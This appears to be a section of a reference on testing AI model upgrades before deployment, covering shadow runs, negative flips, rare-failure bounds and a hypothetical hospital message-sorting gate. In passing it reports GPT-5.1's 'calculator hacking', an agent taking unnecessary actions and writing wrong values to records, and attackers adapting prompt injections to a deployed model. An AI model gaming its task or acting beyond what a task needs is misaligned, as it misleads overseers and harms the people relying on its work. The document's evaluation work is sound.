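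A real disagreement may also be the incumbent's mistake. Suppose two models make 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the candidate is right 97% of the time and the incumbent 95%:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbent right | 9,400 | 100 |
| Incumbent wrong | 300 | 200 |

The models disagree on 400 cases, and the incumbent is wrong in 300 of them. A limit on disagreements would count those 300 improvements against the candidate. The 100 cases that only the candidate gets wrong are negative flips, and they deserve the most attention because people may have come to rely on the incumbent's correct answers.

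Reviewers can find the negative flips by marking all 400 disagreements without knowing which model made which decision. They will still miss the 200 cases in which both models are wrong. Marking a random sample of the agreements can find some of these, but a sample of 300 would contain only about six.

### People adapt to the new model

Cold fronts don't change course when ECMWF upgrades its model, but users may bring harder work to a more capable one. This invented example shows the effect:

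| | Errors on easy requests | Errors on hard requests | Total if 10% are hard | Total if 40% are hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbent | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 9.2% |
| Candidate | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 4.6% |

A shadow run on the incumbent's traffic, where 10% of requests are hard, would correctly show that the candidate makes half as many errors, with an error rate of 1.9% compared with 3.8%. If the share of hard requests rises to 40% after the switch, the candidate's error rate will be 4.6%, which is higher than the incumbent's was before the switch.

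Testers can partly prepare for a change in the mixture of requests by reporting errors separately for each kind of request and calculating the effect of the change. They can't do this for requests that nobody has made yet, but a staged rollout can show how real users respond.

A shadow run cannot show how well the candidate resists attackers who adapt to it. The attacks in a company's records come from people who saw the incumbent's replies and adjusted their wording to get past it. During a shadow run, nobody outside the company sees the candidate's replies, so attackers cannot adjust to its weaknesses. The candidate may resist every recorded attack and still be open to one that would never have worked on the incumbent.

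Attackers can also keep trying. Even with GPT-6 Astra's 99.79% resistance to prompt injection, 1,000 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore presents Deployment Simulation as an addition to red-teaming, in which testers see the candidate's replies and can adapt. But a red team has limited time before release, while attackers can continue for as long as the model is in use.

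### Failures too rare to appear

Like NCEP's 30-day stability run, a shadow run can miss rare faults, and the same formula applies. If each of N independent cases has a chance p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ᴺ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set this equal to 5% and take logarithms:

N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

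p ≈ 3/N

If a particular fault never appears in a shadow run of N cases, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/N. If the true rate were higher, the run would have had less than a 5% chance of not showing the fault. An insurer that handles 200 claims a day would process 12,000 in a 60-day shadow run. If none of them showed a particular fault, the fault could still affect up to one claim in 4,000.

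Even very large tests miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million cases has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million cases, and a tester would need about 30 million cases for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the developer's customers received 100 million replies a day, that failure would happen about ten times daily.

The 3/N rule also holds only if somebody recognises every failure. If a grader notices only half of the failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/N. Unknown kinds of failure are even harder to recognise, because one odd reply may not stand out. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, and assumed that their audit would find anything that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for several unknown kinds, they could rule out only those more common than about one in 35,000.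 The 3/N rule alone would give a limit of about one in 233,000.

Repeated cases weaken the evidence further, as they do in weather tests, because they are not independent. A thousand insurance claims from the same storm provide less evidence than a thousand unrelated claims.

Testers can search for rare failures more efficiently if they know where to look. Suppose a dangerous error can happen only in conversations about medicines, which make up 1% of all conversations. Testing a million of those provides as much evidence about the error as testing a random sample of 100 million from all conversations. To estimate the overall error rate, the tester multiplies the rate in the medicine conversations by 1%. Targeted testing doesn't help if the failure occurs somewhere unexpected, or if it depends on a new ability that the old conversations never require.

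### What a shadow run does find

A shadow run can be worth doing even if it misses some failures, because without it users would also be the first to encounter the common ones. Weather centres hold parallel runs even though these miss rare storms and small losses of accuracy.

A shadow run is best at finding these common faults, such as GPT-5.1's calculator hacking. On live traffic, it can also reveal replies that arrive too late, answers in a format that other software can't read, and requests that the candidate refuses but the incumbent handled. For an agent, it can reveal a wrong first action even when there is no way to know how the rest of the task would have gone.

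A shadow run is also good at finding negative flips in routine decisions that people can check. If the candidate wrongly rejects one claim in 1,000 that the incumbent rightly accepts, the insurer's 60-day run should contain about 12 such claims. Staff reviewing the disagreements can find them before any customer is refused a payment.

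## A promotion gate for high-stakes deployments

The insurer could find those wrongly rejected claims because it ran the candidate on its own cases and had staff who could judge the answers. A developer rarely knows what each customer does with a model's output. A gate for high-stakes uses therefore needs work from both the developer and the organisation that deploys the model.

In tuberculosis screening, for example, some programmes use software that scores chest X-rays for signs of disease, then order a laboratory test for anyone above a chosen threshold. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of one product on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. The newer version was slightly better at telling people with tuberculosis from people without it, but its scores were higher overall.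 At the old threshold, it cleared only 23.1% of people without the disease, down from 45.8%. A programme that kept that threshold would have ordered 36.4% more laboratory tests to find 6.7% more cases. Once the researchers raised the threshold to restore the old detection rate, the two versions performed about equally well. The developer could not have fixed this alone, because each programme chooses its own threshold.

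### Who would run each part

Several researchers have proposed gates for such upgrades. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that organisations using hosted language models write down what the model must do, test each type of risk separately and block any update that misses a threshold. They tried this by hand with 25 prompts on several Claude models and found formatting faults that an overall score could hide, but they set their thresholds by intuition. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a shadow run against the previous version, a new threshold, documented approval and a rollback option for updates to tuberculosis software. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a responsible approver, an audit trail and a rollback plan for every update to software that helps pathologists.

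At least one company has already used its own gate. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint compared 11 candidates with the incumbent and rejected two that could not reliably produce the required format. Staff marked a sample of answers to measure the automated grader's errors, then rejected three more candidates because they could not be confident that these were at least as accurate as the incumbent. This puts the burden of proof on the candidate, as a gate should. But Verint compared average accuracy, which does not show whether a candidate does worse than the incumbent on particular kinds of question.

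The table gives a verdict on how well each part of the weather centres' procedure would work for AI models. The verdicts and the division of work are this reference's own proposal.

| Part | Does it transfer? | Who should run it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen candidate | With changes: the freeze must also cover prompts, tools and thresholds | Developer for the model, deploying organisation for the rest |
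| Replay | With changes: someone has to grade the answers | Both, each on its own records |
| Live shadow run | With changes for single decisions; not at all for complete agent tasks | Deploying organisation |
| Restart after any fault | With changes: some corrections need only a short retest | Deploying organisation |
| Scorecard | With changes: it must list negative flips by severity | Both |
| Independent evaluators | With changes: they need access to the exact version and permission to publish | An outside body, or staff with no stake in the upgrade |
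| User evaluation | As it stands | Deploying organisation |
| Notice | As it stands | Developer for its customers, deploying organisation for its staff |
| Overlap | As it stands | Developer keeps the old version available; deploying organisation chooses when to switch |
| Emergency route | With changes: return to the incumbent first, then repair | Both |

Freezing is easier at a weather centre because the centre holds the code. NCEP's developers hand over a labelled snapshot, and NCO keeps the official copy in its own repository. A company that rents a language model has to trust the developer to keep it fixed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents of nine developers. All nine offered versioned names and five documented a version that customers could keep fixed, but none gave outsiders a way to check that the system in use was the one the developer had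 evaluated. Such a check is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate labels each version with an identifier computed from its contents. For a closed model, the check would also have to cover the system prompt and safety filters.

The deploying organisation also has to freeze the parts of the system it controls. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the new failures that appear when an organisation replaces only the component that finds documents for a model.

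NCEP's rule of restarting the clock after any fault would be hard to follow if every small correction required another month. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports a looser rule, with full retesting after a change to the model's architecture and none after a simple code correction. That is too loose for a language model, because seemingly minor changes around the model made Claude Code worse in 2026. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of tests whenever the model, its prompts or its main documents change. A deploying organisation could use such a set to decide whether to restart. The clock continues if the test results of the corrected and earlier versions differ no more than those of two runs of the same version, and restarts if they differ more.

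User evaluation needs little adaptation, because people who work with the output notice things that developers don't. Soon after NCEP upgraded its NAM regional model in March 2017, a forecaster spotted an error in the wind directions that the developer had missed.

The emergency route should differ from weather practice more than any other part of the gate. Returning to the previous model is easier with language models than with weather models, so rollback can be the normal response to an emergency, provided the deploying organisation has also kept its old prompts and thresholds.

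### Replacing a model that sorts patient messages

Nearly a third of US hospitals have built generative AI into their electronic health records, according to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026). In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to sort 1,000 patient messages a day into urgent and routine, and wants to replace that model. A serious error in this example means marking an emergency as routine.

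In a 30-day shadow run, the candidate sorts 30,000 messages without a serious error. By the 3/N rule, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, or one serious error every ten days. To lower that bound to 1 in 100,000, the hospital would need 300,000 messages without a serious error. That would take 300 days, and the developer might retire the incumbent before then.

Replay can cover much of the gap, giving the hospital the evidence of a 300-day run in little more than a month. If 1% of messages describe an emergency, the 270 days before the run and the 30 days of the run contain about 3,000 emergencies. If the candidate recognises all of them, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1 in 1,000 emergencies, or 1 in 100,000 messages overall.

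This works only if the hospital knows which past messages were emergencies. An emergency that the incumbent marked as routine will be missing from the list if nobody noticed the mistake. The hospital can find some of these by checking who went to an emergency department soon after writing, and others by having nurses read a random sample of messages marked routine.

Targeted tests help with emergencies that rarely appear in the records, such as a reaction to a new drug. Staff should base these tests on real messages. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found colloquial language in 59% of real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, but in only 20% of doctor-written scenarios. Targeted tests can expose a fault, but the hospital can't add them to the 3,000 cases in the calculation because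 they aren't a random sample of patients' messages.

Human review reduces the harm from errors that remain. If nurses read every message the candidate marks as routine and catch nine out of ten of its serious errors, the rate of uncaught serious errors falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. But a vaguely worded message may mislead both the nurse and the model, so the real reduction could be smaller. The hospital can measure part of this reduction by placing a few known emergencies among the routine messages.

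The shadow run also raises an ethical problem. If the candidate flags a possible heart attack that the incumbent has marked as routine, the hospital can't leave the warning unread for the sake of the experiment. It should record both models' decisions, then have a nurse check such cases at once. The comparison of the two decisions remains valid, but the patient's outcome no longer shows what would have happened without the candidate.

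Expecting a month without a serious error may be optimistic. Basu and colleagues tested 13 tools on 2,000 real messages, of which 8.2% described a hazard, a broader category than an emergency. GPT-5.5 caught 32% of the hazards and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 30%. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better. In the safest workflow that met the study's targets, clinicians read every message that at least two tools had flagged. They read 878 of every 1,000 messages, and the workflow still missed five hazards per 1,000. At the invented hospital, that would be 150 missed hazards a month, so the hospital would be comparing two error rates instead of trying to show that serious errors almost never happen.

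### Better on average, worse on some messages

Before the shadow run, the hospital tries both models on 1,000 past messages. The incumbent sorts 900 correctly and the candidate 930. The gain of 30 is the difference between the 70 messages that only the candidate gets right and the 40 that only the incumbent gets right, which are called negative flips.

A paired test uses only the 110 messages on which one model is right and the other wrong. If the models were equally good, each would be expected to win about half of them. The test statistic is

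z = (70 − 40) / √(70 + 40) ≈ 2.9

Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven only about four times in 1,000 tests, so the candidate is very probably better on average. But the test treats every message alike, so it would give the same result whether the 40 negative flips were all harmless or all emergencies. If 1% of messages are emergencies, the sample contains only about ten, far too few to compare the models on them.

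The hospital therefore needs a rule about which flips matter. One possible rule, again this reference's own proposal, is:

| Negative flip | Effect on promotion |
| --- | --- |
| The candidate repeatedly misses a kind of emergency that the incumbent catches | Blocks promotion until a repair or safeguard covers it |
| Errors cluster in one language, age group or illness | Blocks promotion for those messages, which stay with the incumbent |
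| Minor errors with no pattern | Does not block if the gains are larger |
| The error disappears when staff rerun the message several times | Does not block by itself, but counts towards the candidate's error rate |

An absolute ban on new emergency errors could do harm. Suppose the candidate misses two emergencies that the incumbent catches, but catches twelve that the incumbent misses. Rejecting it would leave the twelve undetected. The hospital could instead run both models and alert a nurse if either flags an emergency, though this would raise running costs and cause more false alarms.

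### What studies of model upgrades have found

Even the largest gains in average score can come with many flips. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 test questions, 50 times each. They called a question reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. The table gives four of their nine comparisons.

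| Upgrade and subject | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, hard mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, specialist knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

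When Xu and Wu randomly swapped the version labels, their method found no reliable changes in at least 95% of trials, so luck is unlikely to explain the changes they found with the real labels. But they deliberately chose tests with many questions that the models answered correctly only some of the time. Reliable changes are probably rarer in routine work that both versions do well.

The 3.9-point loss in following instructions almost disappeared when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A reader might not care about those differences, but they might prevent a hospital's software from reading the answer. The deploying organisation has to choose the scoring that matches how it will use the answers.

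Running each test more than once also matters. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a study of small Llama and Qwen models, reports that asking each question once missed 42% of the questions whose success rate had reliably changed. It recommends at least three runs per question, which means at least 6,000 runs for the hospital's 1,000 messages and two models.

An organisation can't assume that a flip rate from someone else's study applies to its own system. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a search query. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, it got wrong 28.0% of the judgements the older model had got right with one prompt, and 11.5% with another. Going back can also cause flips. Replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while returning to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of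 the newer model's. Rollback therefore restores the old behaviour but removes improvements that people may have begun to rely on.

For agents, the scorecard should count actions as well as answers. *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, by the data company Toloka, compared GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on 711 business tasks. GPT-5.6 usually found the right information, but two-thirds of its failures on tasks that GPT-5.5 had reliably completed involved an unnecessary action or a wrong value written to a record.

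Developers can try to prevent flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises methods that train the new model to stay close to the old one's correct answers, sometimes with a fixed cap on the negative flip rate. The paper's own method teaches a model to decline unanswerable questions while limiting how many correct answers it loses. However, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that protecting a classifier's old categories can make it learn new ones less well.

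Another approach keeps the old model for risky cases, but those cases are hard to identify in advance. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several warning signs on six upgrades of small open models and found that none worked best everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions, while comparisons of the two models' word probabilities helped more often with harder mathematics and programming. Most of these signs require access to a model's internal values, which customers of closed models don't have. A hospital would do better to divide messages by subject, using the flips it has found in its own tests.

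### What the gate would cost

A shadow run increases running costs by the share of traffic shadowed multiplied by the candidate's cost per request relative to the incumbent's. If both models cost the same per request, shadowing 1% of traffic adds about 1% to running costs, and shadowing all of it doubles them.

Shadowing a small share of requests is enough only for a large service. A developer that handles 100 million requests a day could shadow 1% and collect a million cases in one day. The hospital has to shadow every case, because 1% would give it only ten a day, or 300 a month, and even a month without errors could not rule out an error rate of 1 in 100.

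Prices from a working system give a rough estimate of what shadowing would cost. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports a median model charge of $0.13 for summarising 30 days of a patient's record and $1.51 for the full history. Shadowing 30,000 messages would cost about $3,900 if sorting a message costs as much as the shorter summary, or about $45,000 if the model has to read the full history each time.

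Grading could cost more than computing. If the two models' results differ as often as in the 1,000-message test, nurses will have about 3,300 messages to grade over the month. At two minutes each, that takes 110 hours. Grading ten messages a day where the models agree adds ten hours. If a nurse's time costs $60 an hour, the total is $7,200, and it doubles if two nurses have to grade each message.

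Later upgrades should take less work because the organisation can reuse its tests. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first change of model, but only a couple of weeks once it had a fixed procedure. OpenAI likewise describes the infrastructure for replaying conversations as a one-time cost.

Protecting privacy adds work that is harder to estimate. A shadow run sends each patient's message to a second model and creates a second set of judgements about that patient. If the candidate comes from another developer, the hospital needs a data-protection agreement with that company before the run begins. The hospital should also limit who can see the candidate's output and, once the evaluation is over, delete all of it except the record needed to justify the decision.

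### Objections to the gate

Most of the delay in this proposal falls on high-stakes users, not on the public launch. The developer would freeze the model and replay conversations before release, and a hospital could start its shadow run afterwards. Limiting the delay to the launch matters because a developer that holds back a better model for a month may lose customers to one that doesn't.

The developer would contribute mainly by keeping the old version running for longer. *AI Assurance* (2026) puts the usual life of a version at 12 to 18 months after general release. Six months' overlap would suit high-stakes customers better than 60 days' notice, and a developer could charge for it. Longer service is possible in practice, as Abraham and Bucknall note that Amazon's cloud service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own.

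A delay also leaves the incumbent's known faults in place, as American forecasters found while they waited for NCEP to correct the GFS. If the hospital's test results hold in use, the incumbent makes 30 more errors a day than the candidate, so a 30-day run adds about 900 errors. Most may be minor, but the hospital should count them. It can reduce the number by promoting the candidate early for subjects in which replay shows large gains and no serious flips. It could also shorten the run when the candidate fixes a dangerous fault.

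*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* criticises testing one fixed model and then leaving it unchanged. It argues for medical systems that keep learning from use, which could adapt to new patients and equipment. But if the model changes every day, earlier test results no longer describe the model in use, and nobody can say which version caused an error. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a compromise, in which a continuing trial adds each new version as another group and drops the old ones. This allows regular updates while still comparing fixed versions.

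Frequent releases are less of a problem for deploying organisations, which can skip some of them. A hospital might upgrade once a year even if the developer releases a model every few months. Each upgrade would then be larger, and the hospital would need a faster way to apply security fixes.

The last objection is that weather centres are public bodies that publish their results, while AI companies compete. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study had terms that restrict or could discourage benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among the reasons. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

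Customers have a practical reason to share results even if developers don't. Ten hospitals that each receive 1,000 messages a day could collect 300,000 in a month, enough to reach the 1 in 100,000 limit, while one hospital alone would need 300 days. They would have to use the same model version, the same prompts and the same definition of a serious error. Each would still need a local check, because a model that is safe for the group overall could fail at a hospital whose patients write differently.
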